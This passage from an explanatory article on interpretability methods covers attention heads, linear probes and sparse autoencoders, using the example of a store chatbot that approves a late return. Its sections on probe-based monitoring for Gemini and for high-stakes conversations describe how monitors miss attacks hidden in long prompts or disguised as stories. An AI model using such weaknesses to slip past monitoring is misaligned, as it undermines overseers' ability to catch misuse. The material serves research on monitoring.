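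Induction can also match words that are related but not identical. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that responds to rhyme. At "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", because the two words share a vowel sound. Like an ordinary induction head, it then copies what it attends to, which makes a line break more likely. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". A search for heads that repeat identical words would miss most of these.

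Retrieval heads do a related job, copying a fact from far back in the context into the answer. To look for them, a researcher can plant a sentence such as "the locker code is 4172" in a long document, ask for the code, and record which heads attend to "4172" while the model writes it. Attention alone only identifies candidates, so the researcher then has to switch them off and compare the result with switching off the same number of other heads. If the model fails to give the code only when the candidates are off, the copying depended on them. Luger and colleagues note that researchers have studied heads that attend over long distances less than others, although studying them could show how a system prompt affects a long conversation.

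### Why a head attends where it does

A heat map shows where a head attends. In the "Aunt Sally" example, knowing that the model attended to "Sally" explains little unless we also know why it attended there and not to "visiting". That depends on the score the head computes before the softmax, which Kamath and colleagues found a way to split into parts.

Their method starts with features, directions in the residual stream that each stand for one property, such as "this is a first name". Suppose the residual stream at the current position is a sum of features $u_a$, and at the earlier position a sum of features $v_b$. The score multiplies the two together, so it becomes a sum over pairs:

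$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i W_Q W_K^{T} x_j^{T} = \sum_a \sum_b u_a W_Q W_K^{T} v_b^{T} + \text{remainder}$$

Each term measures how strongly one feature at the current position matches one feature at the earlier position. The remainder consists of constant terms and whatever the features don't capture.

In a variant of the example, the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". The score for "Sue" has two main sources, which the table illustrates with invented numbers:

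| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Token after Mary" at "Sue" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

With a remainder of 0.7, the total is 6.0. Removing the "Mary" feature at the current position would lower the score by 3.1. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, the weight on "Sue" would fall by a factor of about 22 relative to any token whose score stayed the same, ignoring the scaling by $\sqrt{d_h}$. The two large terms independently increase attention to "Sue", and a single attention weight doesn't show how much each contributes.

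Kamath and colleagues applied the method to simple factual checks. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Yes", and with "red" it outputs "No". Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't match. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". The same heads also responded to whether 18 + 5 = 23 is correct. Surprisingly, the researchers found no clear sign that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question.

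In the kettle case, an engineer could use the method to check whether any head compares "40" with "30", and if so, which features produced the wrong match. A heat map could show at most that a head at one number attended to the other.

The breakdown explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. To explain why a head ignored a token, an observer has to go through the competing scores by hand. Important inputs can also be in the remainder, the part that the features don't capture. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues traced the choice of "1945" to a feature for "correct answer", and confirmed this by suppressing the feature on that option and adding it to wrong ones. But they couldn't fully work out how the model had identified the correct answer, because the relevant inputs were in the remainder.

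Other researchers break down attention scores without a large dictionary of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a method that searches for a small number of directions in which queries and keys have to match, for example on the category of a word, and can measure how much of the score those directions leave unexplained. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) search for the low-dimensional signals that earlier parts of the model produce and that cause a head to attend to a token.

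### Heads with several jobs

A head's behaviour in one experiment may be a small part of what it does. Earlier research had found that one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps the model keep track of the length of a line. When Luger and colleagues examined heads from the model on a broad sample of text, they found that this one also links the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split, and the two parts of years such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776". But when they tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. This limit was not apparent from its attention patterns or the breakdown of its scores.

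The multiple-choice head has a broader function than its name implies. None of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It seems to help find whatever content in the text the model is about to repeat, but Luger and colleagues aren't sure how to describe that function precisely enough to test it.

Another head responds to things that don't belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text the pattern was much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87.

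An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, so the mismatch explains part of the original weight but probably not all of it. The later head's heat map links "Ivory" to "a" but doesn't show "chikumbuso".

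## Probes: testing whether information is present in the activations

Attention weights show which positions a head copies from, but not what information it copies. To find out whether the chatbot's activations encode that the kettle's return, at 40 days, is past the 30-day limit, an engineer at the shop would usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Alain and Bengio fitted a linear probe to each layer of image-recognition networks and found that probes on deeper layers were better at telling the classes apart.

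### Training a probe

With invented numbers, the engineer would proceed like this:

1. Write 2,000 prompts about returns, with different products and delivery dates. Run each one through the model and save the residual stream at one layer and one position, such as layer 30 and the last token of the prompt.
2. Label each saved activation 1 if the return is late and 0 if it is in time.
3. Fit a linear classifier to 1,600 of the activations.
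4. Test the classifier on the other 400.
5. Test it again on prompts of a different kind.

The classifier in step 3 is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $p$ is the predicted probability that the return is late. Fitting adjusts only $w$ and $b$, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. In the larger *Olmo 3* model, $w$ has 5,120 entries. That is more than the number of training examples, so the probe can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Only its accuracy on the held-out prompts is evidence. If half of the returns are late, 94% on those prompts is far above the 50% that guessing would give.

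But the held-out prompts share any flaw in the training prompts. Suppose the engineer used a 30-day limit throughout. A probe that tracks only whether the product arrived more than 30 days ago would still classify every held-out prompt correctly. Testing the probe on prompts with a 60-day limit would reveal this.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives a similar example. A probe trained to predict the location of the robot's target may only predict the location of a red mug if the mug was the only target in the training data. The study calls a property strongly decodable if the probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer after researchers change the input, such as by telling the robot to pick up a blue bowl instead. In the kettle example, changing only the limit from 30 to 60 days should change the prediction from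 "late" to "in time".

### Whether the probe solves the task itself

A probe's accuracy also depends on what the probe can compute. If the activation contains the numbers 40 and 30, a neural network used as the probe could learn to compare them, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the language model had compared them.

Researchers disagree about the remedy, according to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. Some prefer simple probes, so that any success is due to the activation, while others prefer the most powerful probe available, because a weak one may miss information. The injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues is a reason to prefer simple probes for this purpose. It implies that a probe of unlimited power could work out whether the return is late from the activations of almost any model, including one with random weights, so its success wouldn't show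 anything about what the model had computed.

Even a linear probe can do some of the computation itself. Suppose the model stores the days since delivery along one direction and the limit along another. Because subtraction is linear, the probe can subtract one from the other and get the right answer even if the model never compared the two numbers.

One check is a control task, which *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) credits to Hewitt and Liang. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. For the control task, the researcher randomly assigns one of these labels to every word in the vocabulary, so "keys" might always count as a verb. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on the random labels. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus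 the accuracy on the random ones. In an invented example, a probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. A probe that scores 94% and 60% has a selectivity of 34 points, so it is better evidence about the model even though it is less accurate on the real labels.

A simpler check is to shuffle the training labels so that they are unrelated to the activations. A probe trained on the shuffled labels should do no better than chance on held-out data. Repeating this several times shows how high a probe can score by chance.

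Neither check rules out that the probe relies on a property correlated with the one being tested. Shen and colleagues give the example of a probe that identifies grammatical categories with 85% accuracy. Many words nearly always belong to the same category, so the probe may identify the word and map it to its usual category.

### Predicting the activation from its properties

To separate correlated properties, Shen and colleagues reversed the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe starts from known properties of the text, such as the word and its grammatical role, and predicts the activation. Its error is the share of the variance in the activations that it fails to explain:

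$$UV = \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{total sum of squares}}$$

The researcher then removes one property, refits the probe and measures how much the error grows. If the error doesn't grow when grammar is removed and the word is kept, grammar explains nothing that the word doesn't already explain.

An encoding probe also puts different properties on one scale, which the accuracies of ordinary probes don't do. In wav2vec2, a model that processes speech, removing the speech sounds from the encoding probe's inputs increased its error more than removing the speaker did, at every layer. The accuracies of ordinary probes could suggest instead that the model mainly encodes who is speaking, because those probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer.

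The two methods differed most in a version of wav2vec2 trained further to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds from its top layers, although those sounds explained almost none of the variance in them. In BERT, words explained more of the variance than grammar did, but removing the grammar labels increased the error even when the word remained. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes grammar beyond what the words alone explain. This is plausible, but their probe represents each word by a vector from a separate, simpler model, so the grammar labels may help partly because they supply information about the words that those vectors lack.

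Shen and colleagues also caution that a property's contribution, and so its rank, depends on how much detail the researcher uses to describe it, and that the method is observational. A property that explains little of the variance can still determine the output.

### Readable but not used

*When and How Long?* (2026) examines how language models calculate the time between calendar dates. A linear probe recovered the day of the year from the activations almost perfectly. It predicted the sine and cosine of the date's position on a yearly circle, which puts 31 December next to 1 January. But removing the direction that the probe had found didn't change the model's answers.

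They then searched the same layer for directions that did affect the answers, and found a four-dimensional subspace whose removal destroyed the model's performance. The angle between this subspace and the probe's was no different from the angle between two random subspaces, so the date could be read from different directions than the ones the model used to answer.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a case in which models' activations contained information that their answers did not reflect. The models answered yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in which the evidence supported an answer that contradicts common sense. A linear probe recovered the correct answer about 97% of the time, while the models answered correctly only about half the time.

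If the shop's probe predicted "late" from the activations while the chatbot wrote "Yes", the engineer would have a similar puzzle. The model may have computed that the return was late but didn't use that result in a later step, or it may never have compared the numbers and the probe did the subtraction.

To find out whether the answer depends on the probe's direction, the engineer can edit the activation so that the probe gives a different reading. The smallest change that moves the probe's score to a chosen value $t$ is

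$$x' = x + \frac{t - (w \cdot x + b)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If the chatbot's answer changes, the direction can influence the output. But the edit may have produced an activation that never occurs on real text. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised the same objection to replacing attention weights. If the answer stays the same, the model may be using another copy of the information, as with the calendar dates.

Someone who only wants to detect late returns doesn't need to settle this. A smoke alarm is useful even though smoke doesn't cause the fire, and a probe can be a good monitor if its output reliably correlates with what it is meant to detect. But it should detect something that simpler signals miss.

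### What a probe adds to the model's confidence

Carmichael's April 2026 preprint, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, examines how much an observer can learn from a probe about a model's errors beyond what the output probabilities show. It defines observability as how well a linear probe on a middle layer predicts the loss on each token, holding constant the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector. The loss is the negative log-probability of the word that actually comes next, 0.41 for "are" in the earlier example. Confidence is the highest probability the model gives to any token.

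Holding something constant in this way requires a partial correlation. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among children of the same age, the correlation mostly disappears. A partial correlation approximates this comparison without sorting the children into age groups. It predicts shoe size and vocabulary from age, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what remains. For one control variable $c$, the partial correlation between $s$ and $\ell$ is

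$$\rho_{s\ell \mid c} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

Suppose a probe's score and the loss have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the model's lack of confidence. Controlling for confidence, the partial correlation between the score and the loss is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22, so confidence accounts for more than half of the original correlation.

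Carmichael uses rank correlations, which compare how two measures order the tokens, and trains the probe to predict whether a token's loss is higher than confidence and vector length would suggest. Adding controls one after another had these effects:

| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and vector length | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
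| Confidence, vector length and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and vector length removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). The correlation that remains on GPT-2 isn't due to chance, because probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014. A correlation of 0.140 remained when Carmichael controlled for the predictions of a small neural network trained on GPT-2's final layer.

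This is the preprint's most useful result. Anyone who reports that a probe can predict a model's errors should also report how well the output probabilities predict them. However, the result depends heavily on the choice of controls. As the last row of the table shows, controlling for entropy, which an observer can also calculate from the output probabilities, removed more than half of the remaining signal on Qwen 2.5 7B. The 60.3% also applies only to predicting loss. A probe for another property, such as whether a request is malicious, may overlap much less with confidence.

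### Does the architecture decide what a probe can read?

The preprint's title makes a bolder claim, which rests mainly on Pythia, a family of models with different sizes but nearly the same training. Three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored between 0.100 and 0.106, although two of them have 3.5 times as many parameters as the third. The six other models scored between 0.208 and 0.382. Carmichael calls the low scores a collapse. Neither more flexible probes nor reading from other layers raised them to the level of the other models.

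Llama models show a similar drop, from a score of 0.286 at 1 billion parameters to 0.091 at 3 billion and 0.093 at 8 billion. Qwen 2.5 models scored between 0.21 and 0.28 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't cause the drop.

The evidence doesn't show that architecture alone does either. In the Pythia family, only the collapsed models have 24 layers, and only they have 16 heads, so the effects of layer count and head count can't be separated. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same width, but scored 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael infers that the training recipe determines which architectures collapse. This is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

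The measurements taken during training raise a further doubt. They compare a Pythia model that collapsed with one that didn't:

| Training step | 1.4B (24 layers, 16 heads) | 1B (16 layers, 8 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.314 | 0.303 |
| 16,000 | 0.123 | 0.134 |
| 32,000 | 0.113 | 0.252 |
| 64,000 | 0.214 | 0.257 |
| 128,000 | 0.125 | 0.206 |
| 143,000 (final) | 0.106 | 0.246 |

Both models started with high probe scores, so the larger one could produce the signal. It also ended up better at predicting text, so better predictions don't guarantee a more readable model. But the larger model's probe score rose by 0.10 between steps 32,000 and 64,000 and then fell again, a swing about as large as the gap between the collapsed models and the others. If training had stopped at step 64,000, the larger model would not have counted as collapsed. The small error margins in the preprint reflect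 only different starting points for the probe, not repeated training of the language model.

The score also depends on the text used to train the probe. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles still worked on C4, a collection of web pages. When Carmichael trained probes on C4, five of seven models scored slightly below zero, including the 1B Llama model and Mistral 7B. A low score therefore means that this procedure failed to find the signal. Unlike a low rank in Kalman's test, it doesn't prove that the information can't be recovered.

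### One error in eight

Carmichael also tested whether the probes could find wrong answers that a confidence monitor misses. The probe flagged the 20% of answers it scored as most likely to be wrong, and the monitor flagged the 20% with the lowest confidence. In seven of the nine combinations of three models and three question sets, the probe alone flagged between 10.9% and 13.4% of the errors.

The preprint's abstract summarises this as catching about one in eight confident errors that confidence monitoring misses. But the percentages are shares of all errors, and they are close to what random flagging would achieve. A monitor that flags 20% of cases at random also flags 20% of the errors. In a similar test on GPT-2's next-word predictions, the confidence monitor missed about 65% of the errors, so random flagging would catch 20% of those, or 13.0% of all errors. The probe caught 14.9%. Carmichael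 acknowledges this and didn't calculate a random baseline for the question sets.

On answers that were false but fluent and confident, the probes did little better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.57. Operators would most want a probe for these errors, because they can't find them by looking for low confidence.

All of these results come from one independent researcher, Carmichael, who has published the code and results, so others can repeat the measurements. Replications with new training runs would be especially useful because they could show whether the same architectures collapse each time.

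### Detecting high-stakes conversations

Companies can also use probes to monitor what users ask for. Having a second language model read every conversation instead can double the cost of running the service if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations the first model has already computed, so a linear probe adds only several thousand multiplications per token, compared with billions for a second language model. This assumes the probe runs where the activations are, since moving them takes additional resources.

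In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The training data were conversations written by GPT-4o, and the activations came from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records and conversations about mental health. The probes' average AUC was above 0.91, similar to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the probes used about a millionth of the computation.

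A probe with a high AUC can still make too many errors to be used on its own. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary conversations triggered a false alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 of them and raise 990 false alarms, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using the probe as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a language model. With one monitor, sending only the 40% of conversations the probe was least certain about worked as well as sending all of them.

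Some of the probe's mistakes show that it had partly learned to recognise particular words instead of high stakes. It flagged a message from someone who had gone through an emergency exit to pick up a food delivery, but not the same message without the word "emergency". The researchers had filtered their training data to prevent such shortcuts. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the AUC measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels, although human annotators largely agreed with them.

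Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new kind of conversation clearly improved the probes. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best language-model monitor that relied only on a prompt.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has documented most thoroughly how probes behave on the inputs of a real product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

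The simplest probe gives every token a score and averages the scores:

$$f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

One probe, which averaged its scores across all the tokens in a prompt, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. It missed so many in the long prompts because the other tokens dominated the average. If 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack.

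An obvious remedy is to look for the highest score in any short stretch of text. This finds the 100 tokens, but a long prompt then has hundreds of thousands of stretches that could set off a false alarm. One probe of this type missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but wrongly flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests also takes the highest score over windows of ten tokens, but uses learned weights to decide which tokens in each window matter most. The table compares it with other monitors:

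| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Average of token scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
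| Highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% | 8.63% |

The weighted error covers several further test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all traffic is harmless. One probe tested by Kramár and colleagues had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results don't support their claim that it outperforms all the language models they tested. The differences are small and the margins of error wide, so it is safer to say that the best probes came close to the language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

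Using the selected probe for most prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, although the margins of error overlap here too. Google has since added probes for detecting cyberattacks to the public version of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this.

The better probe design solved the problem of long prompts without training on any. Including them would have made training 22 times as expensive. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks by rewriting them as parts of a story, the selected probe missed about five times as many as it did among plain short attacks. The language-model monitor also got worse, but by less.

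A probe can detect only the property that someone chose to label. McKenzie and colleagues point out that developers have to decide in advance which concepts to monitor and collect examples of each, so they can miss a danger nobody anticipated.

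## Splitting activations into features

The chatbot may have written "Yes" because its activations encoded a property nobody would have thought to train a probe for, such as the customer sounding annoyed. To find such causes, the shop's engineer needs a method that starts from the activations and lists the properties they encode.

Researchers have found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The engineer therefore can't rely on listing the most active neurons at the end of the prompt and looking up a single meaning for each.

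### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation has been superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest example stores three features in two numbers, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$u_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad u_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad u_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

An observer reads a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the readings of 1, 0 and 0 are correct. When more than one of these features is active, the readings can contain errors called interference. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears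 at half its strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so all three readings are zero.

Interference causes few errors if features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, at least one is active on about 3% of tokens, but two or more are active on only 0.03%. The model can therefore represent a third feature with errors on about 1% of the tokens where any of the three is active. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes how small artificial models give the most common and important features their own dimensions, while rarer ones share.

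Packing more features into the same neurons makes the errors worse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple". If the five directions are evenly spaced and "apple" lies between the other two, then even though "apple" is absent, its reading is 0.62, while "dog" and "heart" each read 0.19.

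Superposition makes individual numbers polysemantic. In the three-feature example, the second number is 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3, so it responds to both. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways polysemantic neurons can arise, so finding them doesn't prove superposition. In the simplest, a network stores two features at right angles, each pointing halfway between two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere, because two dimensions have room for two features.

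### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(x W_e + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = f W_d + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each row of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors, over a large collection of saved activations, to minimise

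$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. With only this term, a dictionary with more features than dimensions could reconstruct the activation perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The second term penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength, so the autoencoder uses few of them. Researchers usually fix the length of each row of $W_d$ at 1, because training could otherwise avoid this penalty by making the strengths tiny and the rows long.

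The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate feature strengths. Reconstructing a feature of strength 1 with the value $s$ gives a loss of $(1-s)^2 + \lambda s$, which is lowest at $s = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the autoencoder gives 0.95 instead of 1. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features. The website Neuronpedia hosts a dictionary of this kind, released in May 2026, with about 65,000 features for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

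Nothing in the loss rewards features that a person can understand or that the language model uses. Researchers have to test for both afterwards.

A new feature has only a number, so researchers first label it. They run a large collection of text through the model, save the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. For example, Neuronpedia labels feature 3,496 of a 16,384-feature dictionary for Google's Gemma 2B "words related to polarization, particularly in social or scientific contexts". The largest entry in this feature's direction accounts for only 1.2% of the total weight, so nobody could have found the feature by looking at one number in the residual stream.

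Researchers test a label by giving it to a second language model and having it predict where the feature will be active in new text. The new text should include passages where the feature is weak or absent, because a label written from the strongest examples may fit only those. A label can also be misleadingly specific. Neuronpedia shows two automatic labels for one feature of Qwen3-32B. The first is "the impact, the most, the risks", and the second describes common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be". Both could fit a feature for the word "the", but an engineer who saw only the first might think she had found a feature for risk.

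Researchers test the reconstruction by replacing the original activation with $\hat{x}$ during a forward pass and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. Suppose the average loss is 2.0 normally, 8.0 with the activations at that layer set to zero, and 2.3 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction then avoids 5.7 of the 6.0 increase caused by zeroing the activations, or 95%. Even so, the remaining 0.3 can be the difference in loss between a good language model and a much weaker one.

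A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the network. It doesn't show how a layer turned one activation into another. A transcoder does, because it predicts the output of a feed-forward layer from the layer's input:

$$\|\text{FFN}(x) - (f W_d + b_d)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The encoder is the same as before. A transcoder is therefore a copy of the feed-forward layer with many more neurons, very few of which are active at once. Researchers use transcoders to build graphs that link features to one another and to the model's output.

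### Why confidence in dictionaries fell

In 2024 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to extract millions of features from Claude Sonnet. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* reports that one of them represented unsafe code. Strengthening it made Claude write code with a security flaw, and suppressing it made the code harmless. This showed that some features can influence the output. Many researchers hoped that larger dictionaries of features would eventually include everything a model represents.

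In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes restricted to dictionary features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful intent in users' prompts. The gap was wider on kinds of prompts that were missing from the training data, where the linear probes still worked well. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

If a dictionary contained the model's own concepts, a few of its features should have captured harmful intent and carried over to new prompts better than a probe trained from scratch, but they didn't. This result still counts against this idea even though the comparison arguably favours probes, since the researchers already knew what to look for and had labels for it.

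A dictionary's features also depend on choices unrelated to the language model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, varying only the random starting weights, and found that just 30% of the features matched. Increasing the dictionary's size often splits one feature into several narrower ones.

The sparsity term can cause a feature that looks sensible to miss some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose "late return" and "kettle" are directions at right angles, each present with strength 1. Using both features adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. A single "late kettle return" feature that points halfway between them can represent the same activation with strength 1.41, which adds only $1.41\lambda$. If kettles are common enough in the training data, the autoencoder will tend to learn the combined feature. The engineer might then find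 a feature that is active for late returns of toasters and lamps but not kettles, and wrongly conclude that the model hadn't detected that the kettle was late.

Another problem is that the features don't fully reconstruct the original activations. In 2024, OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The missing part may include what an observer most needs, as Kamath and colleagues found when they couldn't work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku had identified "1945" as the correct answer.

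Some of the remainder may not consist of straight directions. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a network that tracks the position of a car. Valid positions lie along a curve, so when the researchers moved the network's activation in a straight line from one position to another, the output became garbled along the way or the car jumped to a different place. A dictionary can cover a curve only with many features that each cover a short stretch, and none of these would show that they belong together.

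According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, feature labels also turned out vaguer than they first seemed. A feature for "God" might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to God. Common summary scores often can't show whether a dictionary has captured something the model learned, so some researchers now compare them with scores for dictionaries trained on models with random weights.

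These findings rule out treating a dictionary as the only correct list of a model's concepts, but an engineer can still use it to get ideas. She can list the features active just before the chatbot wrote "Yes", notice one labelled "annoyed customer", and suppress it to see whether the answer changes. If it does, it doesn't much matter that training from another random start would have produced a different dictionary.

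Researchers still build dictionaries for new models. By June 2026, Neuronpedia listed dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and both sizes of Olmo 3, along with Alibaba's own collection, Qwen Scope. But Goodfire, an interpretability company, added a note to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* in February 2026 saying that it had deprecated the demo interface and API for its dictionary.

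### The claim that neurons are already readable

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that researchers had given up on neurons too early. His working hypothesis is that most neurons in large models have one main job, so an observer can study them directly without a dictionary. The essay drew attention partly because Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view as a co-author of the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

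Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases matter because a clever observer can find something in common between almost any two things, so a proposed meaning is credible only if it also predicts which new images will activate the neuron.

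His alternative to superposition is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron branches out from its first meaning to related ones during training. One neuron began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who sees only the finished neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated. He also blames the old evidence on flaws in InceptionV1's design. When he retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

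*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers and found curve detectors that researchers had missed when they looked at neurons one by one. This suggests that the original model did have superposition worth untangling.

### What the 90% counts

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

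A neuron has two poles because many recent models, including this one, compute its activation from two numbers instead of one:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot g)\,(x \cdot u), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are learned vectors. SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, so the first factor, $\mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g)$, works like a gate. The second factor, $x \cdot u$, can have either sign. If $x \cdot g$ is 3, the activation $a$ is 5.7 when $x \cdot u$ is 2 and −5.7 when $x \cdot u$ is −2. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the two signs push the stream in opposite directions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts each sign as one pole.

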